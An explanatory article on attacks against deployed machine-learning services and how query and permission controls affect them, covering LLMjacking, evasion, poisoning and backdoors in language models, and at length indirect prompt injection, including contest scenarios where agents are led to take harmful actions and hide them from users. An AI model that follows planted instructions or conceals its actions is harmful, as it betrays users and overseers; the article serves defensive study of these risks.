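# Adversarial attacks on deployed machine-learning services and the effect of access controls

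## What is a machine-learning service, and what does an access policy govern?

A machine-learning service is a trained model that other people use over a network. The company that runs the model keeps it on its own computers, and customers send requests and get answers back. Programmers use the model through a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it text or images and act on the result. Most other people use it through a chat product such as ChatGPT, or through an agent, which is a language model that can call tools (a browser, an email account, a code runner) and work through several steps. Many services only classify or predict. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) noted that predictive systems still made up most industrial applications.

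An access policy is any rule about who may use a model and how, or about what the model itself may access and do. Examples include an identity check on new customers and a setting that stops an assistant from deleting files. Whether a rule makes attacks fail more often depends on the attacker's position, and the possible positions are easiest to see by following a single request through the service.

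### One request from start to finish

Suppose a small software company (the operator) has built an email assistant on a model it rents from a large AI company (the provider). A user asks the assistant to summarize the morning's mail.

The operator's software puts the user's words into a message and labels it as coming from a user. It places the operator's own instructions before that message, to tell the model what the assistant is for and how it should behave. Most people in the field call these instructions the system prompt. In its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) instead calls them developer messages and keeps the word "system" for messages that OpenAI itself adds. The user controls every word of the request and normally sees none of the instructions above it, and the operator may not know what the provider has added. However, Vassilev and colleagues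 cite work in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of hidden prompts for some pairings of model and dataset.

The model then receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so instructions and data share a channel. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language-model applications to this shared channel. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which text that someone types into a web form runs as a database command.

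OpenAI ranks messages by authority. Fixed rules in the Model Spec come first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and, last, defaults that can be overridden. Text that a tool returns has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it some. The application labels the messages, so the model cannot raise a message's rank by relabelling it. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the higher-ranking instruction should win when instructions conflict. But a model that learned the ranking in training only tends to follow it, which is a weaker guarantee than a mail server gives when it rejects a command. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

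To retrieve the mail it has to summarise, the model generates a message addressed to the mail tool. The operator's software runs the tool and appends the result to the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer conversation. This loop repeats until the model marks its turn as finished. Anyone who knows the user's address can write part of what the model reads, because the mail is added to the conversation. The loop also turns the model's output into actions, and OpenAI points out that some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard or impossible to undo.

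In the last step, the user sees the answer and sometimes the traffic to and from the tools. Some models also generate a chain of thought, working text that precedes the answer, which OpenAI withholds from users and developers except perhaps in summary. A customer who calls the model directly through the API can often see and change more than a chat user can. Depending on the service, the API may return several alternative answers or log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each token), and it may let the customer adjust how random the output is. On OpenAI's API, the customer also writes the developer messages and can insert "assistant" messages that the model never produced.

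### Three attackers

A customer who attacks a service has an account and sends queries, possibly a great many. Vassilev and colleagues call this capability query access. The attacker may want to make the model produce something its provider forbids, extract hidden information, or copy the model. Query access is easy to get because the service sells it. Queries can also be hard to attribute, since OpenAI notes that the model cannot detect whether an operator's requests come from a separate end user. A provider's limits therefore apply first to the operator's account, and the operator has to police its own users.

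A third party can attack without an account by writing a web page, document or email and waiting for someone else's assistant to read it. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "resource control" for the ability to modify material that the model takes in while it runs. The attacker usually sees neither the user's request nor the answer, and gets information back only if the model's tools can send it out of the system. The victim is the legitimate user, whose account is in good standing.

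Attackers can also reach a model with a customer's stolen credentials. Security companies call the theft of paid model access LLMjacking (from "large language model"), and CrowdStrike (2026) reported a campaign that sent nearly 200,000 API requests in two minutes. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes how it happened. In May 2026 an attacker gained access to a cloud identity with a long-term key, tested what it permitted, and found the AI models blocked at first. The attacker then obtained temporary credentials, raised the account's permissions and completed the remaining requirements in the administrative console. According to SiliconANGLE, those included the use-case form that unlocks model access. Such a form can do little to stop someone willing to lie on it. The attacker then sent the requests until throttling, an automatic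 cap on the request rate, limited them. Many of the requests appeared to come from the attacker's own customers.

Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes an underground trade in model credentials. According to Google figures cited in David's *LLMjacking* (2026), some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and some reached $1 million in total before anyone cut off the access. One reseller offers an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, which Google believes runs on stolen keys.

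One person can hold more than one of these positions. For example, someone who plants a web page can also buy an account and use it to practice the attack.

An attacker's knowledge of a model is distinct from their access to it. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and works through the same interfaces as ordinary users. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For instance, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes. Outsiders who attack a hosted service nearly always start with black-box access, which is why Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks the most practical.

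Restricting access to a service doesn't entirely rule out white-box methods, however. Some companies publish their models' parameters, so an attacker can develop an attack with full knowledge of one of these open-weight models, then try it on a closed service, where it sometimes works. Queries can also reveal facts about a closed model's internals, moving the attacker from black-box access toward gray-box access, or partial knowledge of the model. Defenders also use white-box tests to see how a system holds up against the best-informed attacker it could face.

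### Query controls

Query controls limit who may query a model, how often, and how much its answers reveal. The simplest are requiring an account and a key, and capping requests per minute. A provider can also withhold log probabilities or make its confidence scores less precise, because some attacks use those details.

Providers now add capability tiers, offering the same or similar models with different safeguards to different customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that share one underlying model. A policy determines which customers can use each product. Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, is open to all users, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

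An access policy can combine many separate checks, as OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cybersecurity work does. In November 2026, OpenAI said that an individual applicant needs a paid plan, stronger account security, at least one physical security key and completed identity verification. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the verification includes a government ID. Approved users fall into two tiers, Blue and Red, and the tier determines which models refuse fewer of their requests than usual. On the API, an owner of the customer's organisation must enable access for each project, and requests to the GPT-6 Cyber model must come from an approved internet address. OpenAI may still block an approved user's request or route it to a fallback model, which answers in place of the requested one.

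The checks listed on this page address different attackers. The ID check is aimed at malicious customers, and the physical key at a thief who may have a password but probably lacks the key. An API key is a string that software can copy, so the list of approved addresses presumably does more to stop misuse of a stolen API key than a hardware key used at sign-in. None of these checks addresses an attacker who plants a web page.

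### Permission controls and least privilege

Permission controls limit which data, tools and actions a model can use. They determine which files or database tables it can read, whether it can open web addresses, and which of its actions need a person's approval. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, makes a similar distinction in its AI Exchange, a catalogue of threats and controls. OWASP groups model access control with rate limits, and lists least model privilege and human oversight separately as controls on the impact of unwanted behaviour.

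Least privilege is an old security principle that each part of a system should be given only what its task requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* illustrates it with an assistant much like the one above. The assistant summarises incoming mail, so it needs to read messages, but the developer has picked a ready-made mail tool that can also send them. An attacker emails the user a message containing text that leads the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

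OWASP suggests several ways to break this chain. The developer can choose a tool with no send function. The assistant can log in to the mail service with read-only rights, so the mail service will block any attempt to send, regardless of what the model generates or what the tool contains. Or the user can review each draft and press "send". This last option keeps the feature but relies on the user reading carefully, and people who approve forty drafts a day may stop reading them.

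The read-only login is the most reliable of these because the refusal happens outside the model. More generally, OWASP recommends that downstream systems check every request against their own rules rather than rely on a language model to decide whether an action is allowed. It also recommends that a tool act with the rights of the user it serves. A tool that reads one person's documents through an account with full access can also read everyone else's.

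Even if an assistant can only read email, a planted message might distort its summary, and a user who trusts the summary might act on it. Read-only access also does little to protect the mailbox if the assistant can open any web address, since data can leave by that route. An access policy should therefore consider what the tools can do in combination. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* advises app makers to withhold both web browsing and email sending when the task needs neither.

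### Why the two families need separate judgement

A user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page in which someone has planted instructions. The provider sees one request from a paying customer who has passed the identity check and is well under the rate limit. Cutting that limit from a thousand requests an hour to ten would not affect the attack, which needs only one. If the model follows the planted instructions, the damage depends on what its tools can reach.

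A customer might send a hundred thousand queries to copy the model's behaviour from its answers. Permission controls don't help here, because no mailbox or browser is involved. Capping queries or giving less detailed answers at least makes the copying slower and more expensive. When a thief uses a victim's access, the identity check may already be useless because the victim has passed it. In CrowdStrike's case, throttling finally took effect after about 200,000 requests.

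OWASP also suggests a rate limit on the assistant's mail-sending tool. This shares a name with the cap on customers, but it belongs with the permission controls because it restricts what the model does. OWASP lists it among measures that reduce the damage from an attack without preventing it, and a single email is enough to steal a password.

The separation isn't perfect. An attacker who wants a planted page to work may first test dozens of versions on a purchased account, and strict query controls could make that testing harder. How much harder would have to be measured, and an attacker can also test on an open-weight model, where no provider counts the queries.

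## Which attacks on such services are publicly known, and what access does each need?

Two public catalogues cover most known attacks on machine learning. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks first by the attacker's goal: to deny other people the service (availability), to make it produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker (integrity), or to learn something secret (privacy). For generative models, which produce text or images, they add misuse, which means getting output that the provider has tried to block. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), groups twelve types of attack by where the attacker intervenes: in training, in the model itself, in its inputs or in its outputs.

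The two catalogues sometimes name attacks differently. AISI Japan puts attacks that bypass a model's safeguards under prompt injection, while Vassilev and colleagues define jailbreaking separately, so two figures for "prompt injection" may not measure the same thing. Both catalogues leave ordinary break-ins to conventional cybersecurity, so neither has an entry for stolen credentials.

### Evasion

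In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. A classifier in effect draws boundaries between categories, and an input near a boundary can cross it after a change too small for a person to notice. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can calculate which small change will affect the output most. Without the parameters, an attacker can still query the model and learn from its answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

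The evasion attempts caught in real use are cruder. ID.me runs a face recognition service that several US states used to check people claiming unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020 it found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Federal prosecutors say that a New Jersey man later got fake driving licences past it while wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The 80,000 figure includes only attempts that ID.me noticed, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. The case is relevant to access policy because a provider that verifies new customers by their faces relies on the same kind of model.

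Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it, for example by cropping or blurring. None of the attackers had used the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Pages that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain, so the true number of altered pages could be higher.

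In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still described building models that resist evasion and stay accurate as an open problem. The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that adversarial training raised a small image classifier's accuracy under a white-box attack from about 2% to 52%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 93% to 83%. Newer kinds of model are also vulnerable to evasion. AISI Japan cites 2025 papers on evading speech recognition and models that process images and text together.

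### Membership inference and model inversion

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for instance if everyone in the data had a rare disease. The attack works because models tend to behave differently on examples they trained on, often giving more confident answers. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tested it with only black-box access on classifiers trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon, and found that such models could leak membership, including for a dataset of hospital discharges.

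Membership inference is much less effective against language models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on models of up to a billion parameters. In practical settings, its AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attack also required training many reference models, which few outsiders could afford. Because AUC is an average over records, an attacker may still be able to identify a few training records with confidence even when the AUC is modest.

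Some newer attacks target the collection of documents that a service searches when answering. AISI Japan cites 2025 work on using only ordinary inputs to infer whether a given document is in that collection.

Model inversion uses a model's answers to infer information about its training data. The term covers two kinds of attack. In the first, as *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models* (2020) defines it, the attacker knows some facts about a person in the training data and infers a sensitive one. In the second, the attacker reconstructs a typical example of a category. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart demonstrated both in 2015. They estimated whether a survey respondent had admitted to cheating on a partner, and they recovered recognisable faces from a name and access to a face recognition model. Vassilev and colleagues point out that inversion yields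 images resembling the training data rather than the training images themselves. In face recognition, such an image can still reveal what someone looks like, because each category is one person.

Both attacks by Fredrikson and colleagues used the confidence scores returned with each prediction. The researchers tried countermeasures, including rounding the scores, and concluded that providers could avoid these particular attacks with negligible loss of utility. Membership inference is harder to prevent this way because some versions need only the predicted label.

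Language models can also reproduce passages of their training text word for word, and Vassilev and colleagues report that larger models are more prone to it. The most rigorous protection for training data is differential privacy, a training method that puts a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a single record from the trained model. It usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. It protects only the training data, so it gives no guarantee against model extraction.

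### Poisoning

A poisoning attack corrupts a model while it is learning, usually through its training data. The attacker may want to make the model worse at everything or change its answers in a few chosen cases. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase, so ordinary testing can miss it.

Vassilev and colleagues give the chatbot Tay as the first real-world example. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016 and let it learn from conversations, and users corrupted it within 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter, which also kept learning from whatever strangers sent it.

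Large language models learn mostly from the public web, where anyone can write. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. These results contradicted researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount for a large model.

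Planted text still has to reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text posted in public comment sections, using simulated posts. About 3.4% of the crawled pages they sampled had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages carrying them then passed the filters that developers use to clean training data:

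0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

By their calculation, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents through. The attacker may need even more, since the 3.4% includes pages whose owners might require a login or remove the post.

Later training also weakens the effect. Graf and colleagues planted text favouring one company over a rival, then gave the models the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, and models ten or more times larger kept under 15%. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor fade slowly as training continued on clean data. Even together, the two studies don't demonstrate a complete attack. Graf and colleagues tested poison at 0.001% of the training text or more, at least six times the share that sufficed in Souly and colleagues' largest model. Neither group poisoned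 a commercial assistant through the open web.

Some people are deliberately trying to spoil training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of action against AI, cites tools published this year for feeding bad data to the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. The bad data would still have to get through the kind of filtering that Graf and colleagues modelled.

Defences can act before, during or after training, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). Those that act during or after training need access to the model's internals. An operator who rents a model through an API therefore can't use those defences and has to rely on the provider.

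### The other attacks, and the access each one needs

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour, or parts of its parameters, by querying it. Jailbreaking means getting output that the provider has tried to prevent. In prompt injection, the model processes text containing instructions that its operator or user did not intend it to follow. The planted emails and web pages described earlier are examples of indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions are in content the model reads during a task. Prompt injection overlaps with phishing-style manipulation, which deceives an agent or its user with a false identity, pretext or request. Credential theft covers LLMjacking and any other use of someone else's key, password or session.

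The access listed below follows the two catalogues, except for credential theft. The controls listed could plausibly interfere with each attack, but they may not.

| Attack | Attacker's goal | Access needed | Query controls | Permission controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Make the model misjudge an input | A way to submit the input; many queries or knowledge of the model help to prepare it | Query caps; less detailed scores | Human review before the system acts on a result |
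| Membership inference | Learn whether a record was in the data | Queries, often many | Query caps; labels without scores | Limits on which documents the model can look up; none for training data |
| Model inversion | Infer facts about people in the training data, or typical examples of it | Queries, often many and with confidence scores | Rounded or withheld scores; query caps | None |
| Poisoning | Degrade the model or plant a hidden behaviour | A way to add to the training data | Account checks, if the service learns from its users | Limits on tools, which reduce the damage a poisoned model can do |
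| Model extraction | Copy the model | Queries, usually many | Query caps; less detailed answers; identity checks | None |
| Jailbreaking | Obtain blocked output | Queries | Identity checks; capability tiers; account bans | Limits on tools, if the output would trigger actions |
| Prompt injection | Make the model follow the attacker's instructions | A way to put text where the model will read it | Few for the indirect kind, beyond hindering rehearsal | Limits on data and tools; approval of actions |
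| Credential theft | Use a service as someone else | A stolen key, password or session | Physical security keys; approved addresses; query caps | Limits on what the stolen account can reach |

### How much access attackers have in practice

Research papers usually assume that the attacker has the necessary access. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues checked this assumption by asking 271 people who work on AI systems, between April and July 2023, what outsiders could access. Of the respondents, 32.8% let outsiders send queries and see the outputs but gave no access to the training data or the model. Another 25.1% gave no access to anything, and about as many left at least one of the relevant questions unanswered.

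All six attacks that the survey covered were possible on some respondents' systems, but research often assumed more access than attackers would have. Only 4.1% of respondents reported the access needed for white-box evasion, against 34.6% for black-box evasion. Eight of 11 papers on black-box evasion described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Few respondents set their limit in that range, and most allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. However, an attack that needs 100 queries also works where there is no limit. Adding up the answers, about 29% of respondents allowed at least 100.

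In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. In the survey, 71.6% of respondents said that outsiders could not access their training data. But fewer than half of them avoided public data entirely, so an attacker could still poison the data at its source. Souly and colleagues' later result also shows that the percentage altered matters less, at least for language models.

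The answers are self-reported and come mostly from Europe and North America. Grosse and colleagues didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT. The survey also predates most of today's agents and mixes internal systems with public ones. A company that sells access to a model already lets outsiders query it, so for such services the figures on training data, parameters and query limits are more useful than the share of systems that were closed altogether.

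All this changes how to read a success rate from a laboratory. For a single attempt,

P(success) = P(access) × P(success given access)

and the experiment usually measures only the last term. Even that term depends on what kind of access the researchers assumed. In Eykholt and colleagues' tests, a white-box attack cut an image classifier's accuracy from 93% to 2%, while an attack that could only query the same classifier, and could change each image by no more than before, cut it to 43%. When the researchers let both attacks run until they succeeded, both did so in all 100 trials, after an average of about 7 queries for the first and 63 for the second. In that experiment, losing sight of the model's internals made the attack slower without preventing it. A cap on queries might have made more difference.

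Eykholt and colleagues also examine a 2023 paper on hiding improper look-ups of patient records from a hospital's detection model. With complete access logs, the attacker hid the target look-up 77% of the time, and the extra look-ups made as cover always went undetected. With partial logs, those rates fell to 70% and 25%. The partial logs still contained nearly 25,000 entries a week, whereas Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see about 140.

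An ordinary security failure can give attackers the access that laboratory studies assume, even when that assumption seems too generous. Eykholt and colleagues report that a misconfigured server at Clearview AI, a face recognition company that serves police forces, exposed source code and credentials that an outsider could have used to download information about its models. Survey respondents can report only the access routes they know about. These are good reasons to keep testing against well-informed attackers, as Vassilev and colleagues recommend, but the resulting success rate describes a worst case for the attack tested. Forecasting the rate for a particular service would require an estimate of how often attackers get that much access, which few papers offer.

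## How does prompt injection work, and how often does it succeed?

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data in a single stream of tokens. For example, an app that translates pasted text may follow an instruction in that text instead of translating it.

### Why labels don't solve the problem

The application labels each message, but the labels are also tokens in the same stream as the message text. The model calculates each new token from all the tokens before it, so a label is one influence among thousands, even if training has made it a strong one.

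Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was. It advised organisations to concentrate on reducing the risk and the damage. OpenAI conceded the same month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

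Users often want a model to follow instructions it finds in data, so telling it to ignore all of them wouldn't work. Someone might ask an assistant to do what their landlord requested in an email, or ask a coding agent to install a program by following its documentation. The model has to judge whether the user would want each instruction followed, and much of its evidence is text that an attacker may have written.

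### Direct and indirect injection

Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". A Twitter user used the term "prompt injection" the same month, and the programmer Simon Willison independently chose that name in September and popularized it. The early cases were direct injections, in which the user attacks the app by typing the instruction into it. The victim is usually the operator, whose hidden instructions may leak or whose bot may say something embarrassing.

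In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, summarise the delivery routes the group identified. An attacker can leave the injected text where a model will find it, such as on a web page, or send it to the model, for instance by email. The attacker can also trick a user into pasting it in, or use a short injection to make the model fetch a longer one.

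Indirect prompt injection seems harder to stop than direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, its model rarely failed against direct injection but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content. This may be because an agent has to act on some of what its tools return to do its job.

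### A public competition

Much of the public evidence comes from contests run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first large one, in which people attacked 22 models in March and April 2025 using both direct and indirect injection. A later contest covered only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios, for a share of $40,000 in prizes.

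In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Other scenarios involve coding agents or agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid that action from the user. A program checked the first condition, and a separate judge scored the second. By this standard, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

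The requirement to hide the action makes these rates lower than the rate of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, and about 53% of those cases also passed the second check:

0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085, or 8.5%

For Opus 4.5, about 24% of the harmful actions also passed the second check, so its rate of harmful actions was probably closer to 2% than to 0.5%. A user who notices the problem in the agent's answer may be too late to undo it.

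Despite the low success rate per attempt, participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios (the other four belonged to a trial round). For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

More capable models were not clearly safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a test of difficult science questions and found a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded 8.5% of the time and attacks on Kimi 4.8%. The developer mattered more than capability. The Claude and GPT models had the lowest rates, which suggests that their training made a difference.

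The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, succeeded against Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. One template, with small wording changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that forged messages from the user or the assistant were among those that transferred best, which fits the explanation that models cannot reliably identify who wrote the text they are given.

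Attacks often failed when rerun on the model they had originally beaten, because models' outputs vary from run to run. Against the Claude and GPT models, they still succeeded at least half the time. For someone deploying an agent, a rate like 0.5% therefore means that most attacks almost never work and a few work about half the time, rather than that each planted email has a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding. An attacker who finds one of the few effective attacks can send it to a thousand inboxes.

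Dziemian and colleagues overstate their case when they call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. They chose the term because the attackers had unusual advantages. The attackers could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while a stranger planting text on a web page knows neither. But the contest was open to people of all skill levels, and the total included every exploratory attempt, even those never submitted for judging, so skilled attackers could do better than this average. In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark that used very strong attacks, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

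### The benchmark that followed

Companies that sell models publish their own injection tests, but the tests differ. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in 2026 and found, for example, that Anthropic used Gray Swan's tests while OpenAI used an internal one. A shared benchmark partly avoids this problem. Gray Swan ran further contests, picked out attacks that worked on several models, and now runs those attacks on newer models. The scenarios all involve harm that is hard to reverse, such as leaked private data, deleted files or unwanted payments.

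Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives results for 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a larger version of the benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The figures below are the chance that an attacker succeeds within the given number of attempts.

| Model | Version of the benchmark | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
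| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

In July, the best model from a company other than Anthropic was Muse Spark, against which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time. In September it was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November.

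Opus 5 appears twice in the table, and the rate at which attacks succeeded against it within 15 attempts more than doubled in two months. The September test included nine more scenarios and several hundred more attacks. It also ran with Anthropic's standard blocking filters switched on, which passed some requests to Opus 4.8 as a fallback model. The new attacks are the more likely cause of the increase, because the fallback made little difference for the other models tested. For Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that went to the fallback model and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1's 0.1% rate therefore rests on only five successes.

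The rates for 15 attempts are lower than the single-attempt rates would suggest. If each attempt on GPT 5.6 Sol had the same independent 3.1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 0.38, or 38%

The measured figure was 20.0%, probably because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and repeatedly fail in others. Fable 5.1's results were similarly uneven. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a screen, 0.3% in coding and never when it used other tools. An operator therefore learns more from the figure for its own kind of agent than from the average.

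The comparison between companies needs more caution because Anthropic published it and its own models did best. Anthropic's models ran without protections specific to prompt injection, while rival models ran through their public interfaces, which may include such protections. If they did, the rivals did worse despite that advantage. Other differences could favour Anthropic. Models attacked in the contests tend to do worse on the benchmark because some of its attacks fit them closely. Anthropic flagged this problem for Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, and in September it left out all models that the contests had targeted. Gray Swan also gave laboratories in the 2026 contest the attacks on their own models to help them improve. A laboratory that trains on these attacks may do better on similar ones without becoming equally resistant to new ones.

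Success rates were much higher when Anthropic tested coding agents against a new version of Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive automated attacker. With injection-specific protections off, 90.9% of its attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking mode on, and 56.9% against Fable 5.1. All the successes in the Fable 5.1 test came through its fallback model. With detectors that scan tool results for planted instructions, the rates were still 18.2% and 12.8%. Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, and it had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic considers this far more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, where an attacker doesn't know the victim's set-up and repeated attempts risk detection. That is a fair point, but anyone can buy access to a coding agent and practise on it. The benchmark's 1% figure describes known attacks and doesn't measure the chance that a determined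 attacker finds a new one that works.

### Injections in industrial documents

In November 2026, Watson and colleagues reported a much higher success rate of 65.1%, or 1,953 of 3,000 injections. They had language models produce six kinds of industrial paperwork, including hazard summaries, maintenance orders and customs classifications, from invented source documents. The attacks were simple and fixed in advance, so better attackers can't explain the gap between this rate and the contest's 3.2%.

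The choice of models explains a large part of it. The study tested five models in equal numbers, and their rates were far apart:

| Model | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% |

The first three are small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4o also dates from 2024. The paper gives the Claude model's version as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another, but either is much newer than the other models. The average of 65.1% is high mostly because it includes three small, old models. The higher figures are still relevant to a company that runs such a model on its own computers, perhaps to keep its documents private.

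The success rate also varied with where the researchers put the malicious instruction. In half of the trials, they added it to the end of the prompt, and 73.2% of those injections succeeded. In the other half, they hid it in the source document, as a dishonest supplier might, and 57.0% succeeded. Only the second figure measures indirect injection, because in the first kind of trial the instruction appeared where a user's real requests do, so following it was arguably correct behaviour.

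The study also had a lower standard for success than the contest. A program searched each output for signs that the injection had worked, such as a particular phrase. The model didn't have to use a tool or hide anything from the user. In the contest, an attack usually had to cause a specific harmful action and keep the agent from mentioning it in its answer.

Even the Claude model often followed injections that replaced a true fact with a false one. These succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-4o. Injections that told the Claude model to leave something out worked 5% of the time, and it almost never followed those that told it to drop its instructions, leak information or change the document's format. Watson and colleagues suggest that an injection that replaces a fact looks like an ordinary correction, which real users often make. Being good at spotting suspicious commands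 gives a model little protection against such injections, because the planted text may contain nothing more suspicious than a wrong number.

A supplier who can edit a safety data sheet could also enter a wrong number without using an injection. A model that copied the number faithfully would be working as intended, so training it to resist injection would not prevent the error. Watson and colleagues recommend that companies check such documents against more than one source, which would catch some false entries whether or not an injection caused them.

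## Can an AI agent be deceived the way phishing deceives people?

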